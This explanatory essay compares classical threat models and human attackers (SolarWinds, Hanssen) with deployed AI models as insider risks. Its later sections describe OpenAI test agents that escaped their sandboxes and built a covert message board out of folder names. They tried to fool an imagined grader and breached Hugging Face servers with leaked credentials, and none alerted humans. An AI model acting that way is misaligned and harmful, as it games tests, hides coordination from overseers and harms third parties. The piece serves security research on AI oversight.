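# How a deployed AI model differs from a human attacker in security threat models

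## What a threat model assumes about the attacker

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what access, knowledge, abilities and aims they would have. Engineers write one before they choose defences, because the strength of a lock, a password rule or a cipher depends on who is trying to break it. Most threat models describe human attackers, such as a thief, a rival firm, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge. Some researchers now also include the AI model that an organisation runs, which may write the organisation's software, read its files and hold some of its passwords.

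Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that government agencies and their contractors should treat a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, meaning a person or system that can do harm through access the organisation legitimately gave it. They found that most of the official insider-risk policies they surveyed cover only persons. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one because a model, like an employee, has privileged access and can act against the organisation's wishes. These shared features determine what harm is possible, but not how the attacker would go about it, which differs a good deal between a model and a person.

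### What goes into a threat model

*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives the most widely used definition of a threat model in internet engineering. It is a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It says that a threat model describes the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can use against a resource: what information the attacker has, how much computing power, and how much it controls.

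A threat model also has to leave some threats out. According to *The Internet Threat Model*, a section of a textbook on the protocols that protect web traffic, designers who never say which attacks they will ignore usually end in deadlock because they try to counter every threat anyone can think of. The internet's own threat model excludes a great deal. IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* recounts that it assumes the computers at both ends of an exchange are sound and gives the attacker nearly complete control of everything between them. Rescorla and Korver thought it extraordinarily difficult to protect against a compromised end system, though good design could limit the damage. An AI model working on an organisation's own servers is in a place that this threat model assumes to be safe.

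Engineers revise threat models when a new kind of attacker appears. The RFC Editor's *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, another document in the IETF's series, starts with an idealised eavesdropper that can listen across the whole internet undetected, then expands the eavesdropper's assumed abilities to match attacks that had become known.

### Three classical attackers

The oldest assumption still in daily use dates from 1883, when Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. This applied to the tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not to the key. Too many officers carried such things for an army to keep them hidden, and one might be lost in any engagement. He wanted the French war ministry to accept only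 a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. A threat model that follows the principle therefore assumes that the attacker knows the design.

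*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defines what an attacker on a network can do. The attacker, which the paper calls a "saboteur", can obtain any message that passes through the network. It is also a legitimate user, so it can start a conversation with any other user and receive conversations that others start. It cannot break the encryption, but it often doesn't need to. Suppose user A sends B a secret M as E_B(M), encrypted so that only B can read it, with A's name outside the encryption. B's software confirms receipt by sending M back, encrypted for whichever user is named on the outside. The saboteur Z intercepts the message, replaces A's name with its own and sends it on. B then returns E_Z(M), which Z can read. Dolev and Yao treat every such attack as a string of operations in which an encryption and its matching decryption cancel out. A protocol is insecure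 if the saboteur can assemble any string that leaves M unencrypted. Because the attacker is defined this exactly, a computer can decide whether a protocol is safe. For protocols that add users' names to the messages, the time needed grows no faster than the eighth power of the protocol's length. A later textbook section, *The Dolev-Yao model*, describes this attacker as the basis of virtually all the work that followed.

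James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study of how a customer could detect misuse from its audit trails, the computer logs it kept largely for accounting, sorts attackers by what they have permission to do. Someone with no right to use the computer commits external penetration, even if he is an employee with a pass to the building. A computer user who reaches data he has no right to see commits internal penetration. A user who misuses a computer and data he has every right to use commits misfeasance, which is hard to detect because his sessions may look normal. The study concedes that no workable statistical method will detect a user who takes two more records than he needs or prints Snoopy calendars. It also includes the attacker's aims, which Rescorla and Korver's definition lacks, by defining a threat as a possible deliberate attempt to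 read information, to alter it, or to make a system unreliable or unusable. A deployed AI model that went wrong while using only the permissions it had would fall under misfeasance.

### What these models take for granted

None of these papers states that the attacker is a single person with a memory and time to spare, and there was no reason to state it. The assumption shows in their details and in the security practice that developed around them.

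A threat model first assumes that there is one attacker. Dolev and Yao's saboteur has only one private decryption function, its own. James P. Anderson Co. assumes that each username belongs to one person with habits, and proposes to catch an impostor by looking for departures from those habits, such as logons at odd hours, use of unfamiliar files, or a volume of data more than 2.58 standard deviations from that user's average. The company acknowledges that this method works less well when a user's habits are less regular. For example, no logon is outside normal hours for a user who normally works at any hour of any day.

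Threat models also assume that the attacker remembers. Some officers of Kerckhoffs's day thought a cipher was good enough if it resisted attack for three or four hours, since battlefield orders are out of date by then. He answered that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Memory matters even more in one of Dolev and Yao's examples, where the protocol's designers put the sender's name inside the encryption and then added another layer of encryption. The attacker, Z, intercepts B's reply to A. Z then opens a conversation with A, whose automatic answer removes one layer, and uses the result in another conversation, where A's answer removes the last. The attack would fail if Z could not carry anything from one conversation to the next.

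An attacker prepares where the defender cannot see. A codebreaker works at his own desk, and the army whose messages he reads learns nothing of his failures. Password guessers in 1980 had much the same freedom. They could try one logon after another, and according to James P. Anderson Co., most large systems did not record the failures because doing so would have used too much of the machine's capacity. An attacker in that position can try again as often as it likes and loses only time when an attempt fails.

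The attacker is also assumed to set its own pace. Dolev and Yao count a protocol as insecure even if the saboteur has to wait for A to write to B, which may never happen. They call this a conservative definition, concerned with the worst case, and treat the "impatient saboteur", who only starts conversations and never waits for one, as a special case. Patience also helped against early monitoring software. To save storage, the prototype in the 1980 study deleted any history record that had not been updated for fifteen days. If a user stayed away that long, the program had no past behaviour to compare him with when he returned, although it did tell the security officer that it was opening a new record.

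This picture fits real attackers well enough to explain why it lasted. Examples include Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, and the intruders who came in through SolarWinds's software.

### An afternoon with a coding agent

It is easiest to see how an AI model carries out a task in an ordinary job. For example, a developer opens a repository (the store of a program's source code and its history) and asks a coding agent to find out why the monthly reports load slowly.

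A model is a trained AI system, defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer's request starts a copy of the model, a running instance with its own task and working text. Colleagues may start forty more copies on other tasks at the same moment, all sharing the same weights. A copy that can use tools such as a command line or a browser is an agent. This one reads files, times the program, rewrites a database query and repeats the tests. Its work from the request to the finished change is one run, which resembles the "job or session" that James P. Anderson Co. took as the natural unit of computer use, with a definite beginning and end. The next run will normally begin with no memory of this one, unless somebody, or the agent itself, has left notes that the next copy will find.

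The run leaves a transcript, the stored record of inputs, outputs and tool calls. If the operator keeps the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, the transcript includes that too. In this run, the chain of thought might be a few paragraphs on whether the database or the web page is causing the delay.

All this is deployment, the use of a model for real work inside or outside the company that developed it. It would instead be an evaluation if a tester had built the repository to see whether the agent would quietly delete a test that no legitimate code change could pass. An evaluation is a run set up to measure what a model can do or tends to do.

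### Five properties that set the model apart

A misaligned agent pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend. Five properties of its situation do not fit the classical threat model's assumptions about an attacker.

- A model works as many copies at the same time, where the classical threat model expects one continuing actor with one set of habits.
- A run normally starts without memory of earlier runs, whereas the classical attacker keeps what it learns and builds on it.
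- The operator can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, which takes away most of the privacy in which a human attacker prepares.
- An agent cannot rehearse against the real defences, because any attempt on them is already an attempted attack; the codebreaker and the password guesser could fail all week and try again.
- To stay unnoticed over many thousands of runs, a model would have to keep its attack rate (the share of runs in which it attempts something harmful) very low, and it must do so through copies that may know nothing of one another, while a human attacker simply decides when to move.

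These five differences are tendencies of present-day systems, and operators can weaken any of them. For example, a shared folder gives copies a memory, and logs protect nothing until somebody reads them. Not all five favour the defender. Forty copies offer forty chances to notice something wrong, but they can also do more work than one.

A threat model can list the AI model as a possible attacker without accusing it of anything, because it assumes hostile intent only for planning. Kerckhoffs argued that a secret known to many clerks and junior staff would get out, and that one could expect this without doubting their honesty. James P. Anderson Co. took most computer use to be "benign and proper" but still recommended auditing some users at random. The official definitions of insider risk that Pistillo and colleagues quote do not require malice, and they cover carelessness and honest mistakes.

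The likelihood of the hostile case is a separate question, and most of what researchers knew in 2026 about agents that break rules came from tests rather than ordinary use. Pistillo and colleagues list sabotage, blackmail, covert attempts to reach restricted tools and attempts by models to exfiltrate their own weights, all from research settings. They add that such behaviour in a controlled, adversarial test does not entail the same behaviour in deployment, though they also point to occasional anomalies in real use. An agent that deletes an impossible test during an evaluation has shown that it can do so under that pressure. How often it would do the same in a developer's repository depends on how often ordinary work applies similar pressure. An evaluation built to apply that pressure every time cannot measure how often it occurs in ordinary work.

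## The human baseline: the SolarWinds intruders and Robert Hanssen

Two attacks that investigators later reconstructed in detail show how people use memory, privacy and time. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and hid a backdoor (a concealed way into a computer) in a program that the company sent to its customers. Robert Hanssen, an agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, he already had authorised access. Neither case is typical, since most thieves and disgruntled employees have less patience and money, and attackers whom nobody noticed can't be studied. The two cases are best read as examples of what capable people have managed when defences were weak.

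### A test run inside SolarWinds

The intruders targeted Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Administrators commonly give Orion wide privileges so that it can access everything it has to monitor, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Anyone who could alter an Orion update could therefore enter a customer's network through software the customer trusted.

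Investigators moved the date of the break-in back as they learned more. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity then known to the company to September 2019. Four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the intruders had been studying its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) likewise gives a date as early as January 2019, relying on the company's chief executive. SolarWinds still could not say how the intruders had entered. They might have used an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed a password or deceived an employee.

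During those nine months they moved files that SolarWinds believes contained Orion's source code, and they read some employees' email. They also worked out how the company built its software. A build is the automated step that turns source code into a finished product, and the intruders wanted to add their own code during that step so that the stored source code would look untouched.

Before adding the real backdoor to SolarWinds's Orion software in February 2020, the intruders tested whether they could insert code without setting off an alarm or alerting Orion's developers. Cybersecurity Dive, using SolarWinds's own timeline, dates the first known test to 12 September 2019. The version of Orion released that October contained the test modifications, and Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent it to customers.

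This rehearsal used the real build system, developers and release process. If a developer had noticed a strange line of code in October, the intruders might have lost their access, but they would not have exposed the backdoor or its purpose. Nobody noticed, and the intruders had four months to use what they had learned.

The intruders did much of their other preparation where SolarWinds could not see it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the intruders acquired most of the campaign's infrastructure between December 2019 and March 2020, although they had registered at least one web domain in August 2019. They also wrote Sunspot, the program that would insert the backdoor. Its file has a build time of 20 February 2020.

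*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how the program worked. Every second, Sunspot checked whether the build server was compiling software. If the software was Orion, Sunspot backed up one source file, replaced it with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Before the swap, it checked that both files were the versions Sunspot's developers expected, because a mismatch could break the build and lead SolarWinds's engineers to look for the cause. It also suppressed warnings that the added code might produce. The operators could signal it to finish its current work and stop, which was safer than killing it halfway through a swap.

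CrowdStrike noticed that the numbered error codes in Sunspot's log do not follow the order in which the program runs. This suggests that the developers added the codes as they debugged different parts of the program. SolarWinds had no chance to see any mistakes they made at that stage.

### Two weeks of silence and a short list of victims

Customers could download the altered updates, which carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature, from late March to early June 2020. Once a customer had installed one, the backdoor, which investigators named Sunburst, did nothing for about two weeks. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by FireEye, the security company that discovered the campaign, explains that Sunburst compared the date on its own file with the current date and continued only if the file was older than a randomly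 chosen limit of 12 to 14 days. A cautious customer could have tested the update on a spare machine for a week and found nothing wrong.

After the wait, Sunburst looked for antivirus and analysis tools and stayed inactive if it found certain ones. It then tried to contact the intruders' servers at irregular intervals of one minute to nine hours. The first contact included a coded form of the victim's network name. Depending on the victim, the intruders could reply with the address of a server that would issue further commands, or with an address that made Sunburst shut down permanently.

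The SolarWinds intruders pursued very few of the networks open to them. SolarWinds counted up to 18,000 customers who had downloaded an affected version and estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through Sunburst. SecurityWeek cites a US government count of roughly 100 private companies and nine federal agencies. The government's slightly higher count may include victims reached in other ways, since CISA found that the intruders also guessed passwords and abused poorly secured administrator accounts.

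Fewer than 100 out of 18,000 is less than 0.6%, but that percentage exaggerates the intruders' restraint. The 18,000 includes customers who never installed the update and others who installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach its operators. Even so, SolarWinds believes that only a very small proportion of the servers with internet access ever communicated with the intruders. Restraint lowered their risk of detection, because every extra victim would have brought another security team that might notice something.

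They took similar care with the victims they chose. According to iTnews' *Microsoft details "incredible effort" to hide by SolarWinds hackers*, Microsoft's researchers concluded that the intruders spent a month or so selecting targets and building separate tools for each one. FireEye found that in many cases they also used separate servers for each victim, so a defender who identified a server in one network could not count on finding it in the next. To run a tool, they replaced a legitimate program with it, ran it, and then restored the original. They deleted their backdoors once they could log in like ordinary users. In June 2020 they also removed Sunburst from SolarWinds's systems.

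SolarWinds investigated two customer support cases that it later thought might be related to the attack, one of them with two outside security firms, but missed the backdoor both times. FireEye, itself a victim, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its findings the next day. By then, nearly two years had passed since the earliest likely date of entry, and almost ten months since the intruders began inserting the real backdoor.

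The attacker was an organisation, so its memory could be spread across colleagues and files, and it could continue if one officer left. But its recognisable identity was a weakness. As soon as FireEye understood one intrusion, it published signatures that other organisations could use to search their own networks for the same attacker. The attacker used separate tools and servers to limit this damage.

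### Hanssen's long pauses

Pistillo and colleagues cite Hanssen as an example of a human insider with authorised access to secrets. The official public account of his case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), a 31-page summary of a much longer classified report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Investigators examined more than 368,000 pages of material and interviewed Hanssen at length. His motives are harder to establish than his actions, because much of the evidence about them comes from Hanssen himself and the investigators did not always believe him.

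Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence, which was responsible for catching spies like him. His first period of spying began in November 1979, when he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He stopped in the spring of 1981 after his wife found him reading a message from the GRU in their basement.

In October 1985 Hanssen volunteered to the KGB under the name "Ramon Garcia". This second period of spying lasted until December 1991, when he collected $12,000 and broke off contact. He told investigators that he had felt increasingly guilty. They were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new joint search for a mole. Except for one failed approach to a GRU officer in July 1993, he stayed away from the Russians until July 1999. The FBI arrested him on 18 February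 2001.

Hanssen was an active spy for a total of about nine of those twenty-one years. During the pauses he made no deliveries and collected no money, so he gave investigators little new to trace. The pause after 1991 is the best evidence that he adjusted his pace to the risk.

Hanssen's other changes of pace look less planned. His wife caused the first pause, and his return in 1999 owed a good deal to credit card debts, loans and school fees. His approach to a GRU officer in 1993 was plainly reckless, and it shows that an attacker who can choose when to act may choose badly. He walked up to the officer in the garage of the man's apartment building, said he was an FBI agent, gave his old KGB alias and tried to hand over a package. The officer refused it. The Russians apparently took the approach for an official American provocation and protested to the US government, and the FBI opened an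 investigation.

Hanssen could also carry what he knew from one period into the next. Much of what he gave the KGB from 1985 onward came from an earlier job analysing Soviet intelligence. Within two months he had named two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI, and both were later executed. He also remembered not to tell the KGB that he had once worked for the GRU. When he returned to spying in 1999, he used the same alias and suggested a drop site (a hiding place for packages) from his second period.

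Investigators believed that avoiding being caught once made it easier for Hanssen to start spying again. That experience, and two occasions when colleagues learned that he had broken the rules, were the nearest he came to practice. In the early 1990s he broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors, became nervous, and reported it to management as a demonstration of poor computer security. Nobody questioned the story. Some years later the FBI's computer specialists discovered that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and suffered no consequences. There is no sign that he intended either episode as a test, but he could see from both how little the bureau did about a breach it knew of.

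### What he learned from the FBI's own files

From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office. The job took a few hours a day, and in six years nobody wrote a performance evaluation of him. The FBI gave him a computer connected to Automated Case Support (ACS), its electronic system for case files, and he used it to search for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages and signals with the Russians.

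Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) reports that Hanssen used only his ordinary rights in the FBI's Automated Case Support (ACS) system to open thousands of files in which he had no legitimate interest. James P. Anderson Co. would have called this misfeasance.

In the spring of 1999 one of Hanssen's searches turned up the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation. The FBI was looking for a mole, who was in fact Hanssen, but was investigating a CIA officer instead. The FBI had never meant to put these documents in ACS, but employees had uploaded many of them through error or poor training. Within a day Hanssen had the suspect's name. He decided to warn the KGB about the investigation and, as he put it, "save" the suspect. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives this discovery and his debts as the two reasons he returned to spying.

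An insider who can read the defender's files can therefore follow the investigation as well as steal secrets. Hanssen learned whether his name had come up, whom the bureau suspected instead, and how far the inquiry into his own 1993 approach had got. He also followed that inquiry by computer. Each time he searched for his own address and nobody asked him why, he had a little more reason to think that nobody was checking. The SolarWinds intruders looked for similar information. CISA saw them target the email accounts of IT staff and incident responders, and advised victims to discuss their plans on channels outside the compromised network.

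Such information can also mislead, because an empty search result means either that there is no investigation or that the investigators have kept it out of the system. In late 2000 the FBI received information identifying Hanssen as the mole. It offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and he began work there in January 2001. Five weeks later he left another package for the Russians, and the FBI arrested him the same day.

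His searches could have exposed him much earlier. ACS could record who had looked for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after someone alleged wrongdoing. Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) reports that a commission led by William Webster, a former director of the bureau, concluded that Hanssen's searches could have alerted an auditor. They would have been unusually good evidence, because an agent might explain why he had opened a case file outside his duties, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for repeatedly searching for one's own drop sites.

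The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was not a "master spy". He once used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, and he deposited much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He went undetected for so long mainly because the bureau trusted its staff and seldom checked on them. His case is therefore weaker evidence of human skill than the SolarWinds attack, though it shows how much an ordinary employee can do with a good memory and plenty of time.

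### Five human capacities

The table lists the evidence for each capacity. The evidence is uneven, especially for practice, where Hanssen's record contains nothing like the intruders' test run.

| Capacity | SolarWinds intruders, 2019–2020 | Robert Hanssen, 1979–2001 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continuing identity | One intelligence service ran the operation from entry to clean-up, often with separate servers for each victim to hide the connection | One man, who used the alias "Ramon Garcia" from 1985 and took it up again in 1999 | GAO; FireEye; DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
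| Memory | Studied SolarWinds for at least nine months before the test run, and knew the build process before writing Sunspot | Sold knowledge from an earlier job; returned to an old drop site after more than seven years | SolarWinds; CrowdStrike; DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| Private preparation | Acquired servers and debugged Sunspot out of the company's sight | Made encryption devices while on duty; collected case files for over a year before his last successful delivery | Unit 42; CrowdStrike; DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
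| Practice | Put test code into the October 2019 release, four months before the real backdoor | No known rehearsal, but each escape made it easier to start again | SolarWinds; DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| Control of pace | Built in a wait of 12 to 14 days; exploited fewer than 100 of up to 18,000 customers who downloaded the update | Inactive for about twelve of twenty-one years, though not always by design | FireEye; SolarWinds; DOJ Office of the Inspector General |

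## Parallel copies: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

Hanssen worked alone, and somebody had to hire, brief and pay the team behind the SolarWinds intrusion. In July 2026, several hundred copies of AI models formed a team within days without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Agents taking the test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to share and download.

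Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that might be misaligned. The other account is OpenAI's technical report, which gives more detail about the break-in and how the company had trained the models. Neither account is fully independent, because OpenAI wrote one and could remove non-public information from the other. The investigators state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also relied on one of the models involved to sift through more than a thousand very long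 transcripts, and they warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to write an exploit, a working attack that uses that vulnerability. To prove that the exploit works, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. The instructions allowed only the vulnerability named in the task and stated that any other route would count as a failure.

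Many of the tasks probably had no solution. A real vulnerability can still be useless to an attacker, and it is not always easy to tell when that is so. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

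OpenAI started launching the agents on 7 July. It launched at least tens of thousands, and some could run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with one another.

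The agents did share one system, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI ran using a product called Artifactory. Their sandboxes could reach it because agents often need to install standard packages. Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so an agent that looked around the store could see what others had fetched and infer that it was not the only one using it.

### A message board made of folder names

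Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the target program threw away the output of the faulty code. The agent had already noticed that it could create folders in the package store and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, slightly more than half offered information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Folder names are short, so agents split longer files and posted each piece as a separate folder name. The 5,161 files from that week took up nearly a million entries.

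Other agents had set up a board elsewhere in the store about five hours before PHASEONE10841's, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. Agents had also left one another messages during training since May, though OpenAI had wiped the most recent board on 6 July, when it replaced a compromised installation of Artifactory.

Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent suggested that all the flags came from a single formula, which would let any agent calculate its own flag without attacking anything. Another agent later extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The agents could now have got perfect scores by submitting calculated flags, but they thought this would fail. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a model would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not included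 that check in its version, but hundreds of agents then spent several days trying to fool it.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found it. The second agent had a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The second agent became one of the board's main organisers, and reasoned early on that it should set up a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself.

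The successor assigned other agents to three projects. One group tried to replace the target programs with easier versions, another worked on altering the transcripts that the imagined examiner would read, and a third tried to interfere with the grading program. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. The successor's share of assignments fell from about a fifth on 9 July to about a twentieth on 11 July, as other agents began to direct the attack on Hugging Face.

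The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, put a hold on other agents' changes, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a backup looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate, and left the new arrangement in place.

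Wijk and colleagues believe the board let the agents do several things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, even in a very long run. Their best evidence is a series of experiments in which agents risked their own runs to learn something that only the others could use. The researchers are less sure how much the rest of the coordination helped, since some of it may have distracted the agents from their goal. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way past the examiner they imagined.

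### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the effort to fool the examiner. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of another model attempting similar tasks, and asked on the board whether anyone could access it. At about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials (fourteen, according to OpenAI) that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them.

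Early the next morning, 38148c uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server return confidential information when it opened the file. Another agent repeated the attack and posted it for others to use. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects. Shortly after 16:00, about thirty hours after the first credentials had appeared on the board, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. JAN183411 became one of the attack's coordinators, which assigned other agents to "lanes" of work. Less than thirteen hours later, the agents had administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

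About 700 agents took part. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack.

In both accounts the agents wanted to pass the test, but the accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes the episode as an attempt to find or steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think that most agents cared more about learning how the scoring worked, because many were already convinced that their task had no answer. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned the scoring program and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlap, and they did not have time to check them carefully.

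### Recruitment at almost no cost

A person who wants accomplices has to find them, decide whether to trust them and give them a reason to help. Approaching them is also risky, as Hanssen's failed approach to a GRU officer showed.

An agent could draw others into the attack just by posting what it was doing on the message board. The investigators classified 100 agents' reasons for joining, and only 25 had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or as part of a division of labour. Most saw what the others were doing and found their own reason to take part. On 11 July, agents typically joined the attack very soon after discovering the board.

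The agents also didn't need a reward for helping. Wijk and colleagues found that they usually shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and only a few asked for a favour in return. The investigators saw no agents try to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Recruits also needed little briefing. Messages on the board were so compressed that an outsider could hardly read them, but agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks.

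OpenAI unintentionally supplied both the agents that carried out the attack and most of the equipment they used. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, the agents in July did not have to acquire servers first. They were already running, with tools and a computing budget, when they found the board, and more joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The more copies of a model an organisation runs, the more agents it makes available to a potential attacker.

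Parallel copies also undermine the habit-based monitoring that James P. Anderson Co. proposed. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential. If thousands of agents with different tasks use the same login, almost any activity is normal for it, so unusual behaviour is hard to recognise. Giving each agent its own login would solve part of the problem, but a monitor that examined each login separately could still miss an attack that hundreds of agents had divided into small pieces.

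A defender might exploit how easily the agents recruited each other. At first nobody on the board could prove who they were, and any agent that could create a folder could issue an order. Agents followed instructions from strangers, including instructions to stop. A security team that found the board in time could have posted a veto. Nobody tried this, so it is unknown whether the agents would have obeyed. OpenAI now plans to train its models to better resist messages from unverified sources. If the training works, a rogue agent would find it harder to recruit other copies, but a defender's fake veto might also be less effective.

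### One decision or seven hundred

Large human conspiracies are fragile partly because people differ. The more people a conspirator asks to join, the more likely one is to refuse and tell the authorities. Copies of a model may not offer the same protection.

Suppose an attacker recruits 700 accomplices, each with a 1% chance of refusing and reporting the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. If they share one disposition, so that they would all make the same choice, the chance that nobody reports it is 99%.

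The average number of reports is seven in both cases. With independent recruits, the defender would usually receive between two and twelve reports. With identical recruits, it would receive 700 reports once in a hundred attacks and none in the other ninety-nine. Someone who knew only the average could easily think the two groups were equally safe to employ.

The agents in July look closer to the second group. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. The investigators also had a model search all roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human or thought about it. It found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

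These figures do not prove that the copies shared one disposition, because a group of agents that each had an independent 90% chance of joining would produce the same participation rate. Independent decisions could also explain the lack of reports if each agent was unlikely enough to report. At a 0.1% chance per agent, there would be about an even chance that none of 700 reported anything. One attack can show how agents behaved on average, but it would take several to show whether copies of a model tend to join or hold back together.

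The agents also influenced one another, which can make even agents that started out different act alike. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Others saw no way to report what they had found. One noted that there was no user to notify, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. The lack of an obvious channel may therefore explain the absence of reports as much as the agents' loyalty to one another does. OpenAI could test this fairly easily by giving agents a reporting tool and repeating a similar situation in a properly sealed environment.

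What agents did before they could copy one another is better evidence of shared dispositions. Agents set up two separate message boards on 8 July, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. In each case the agents faced similar problems with similar tools, so some resemblance is unsurprising, but neither had the other's example to follow.

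OpenAI traces the habit of building message boards to training. It had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool left notes in shared systems, other agents found them, and the agents began helping each other. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply, although unauthorised communication overall did not become much more common. The research model had also trained while agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet through Artifactory. Its copies did not need to remember any particular conversation to have the same inclination in the July test.

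Shared dispositions also weaken defences that rely on a second reviewer. Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, on the assumption that both are unlikely to be corrupt or careless in the same way. A second copy of the same model offers much less assurance, even if its instructions give it a different job title. A different model may not be fully independent either. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack alongside the research model. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

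### The agents that held back

At least one agent refused to take part. It worked out that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, described this as malicious activity in its chain of thought, and decided to avoid it. Another agent realised that a credential it had obtained would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access in other ways.

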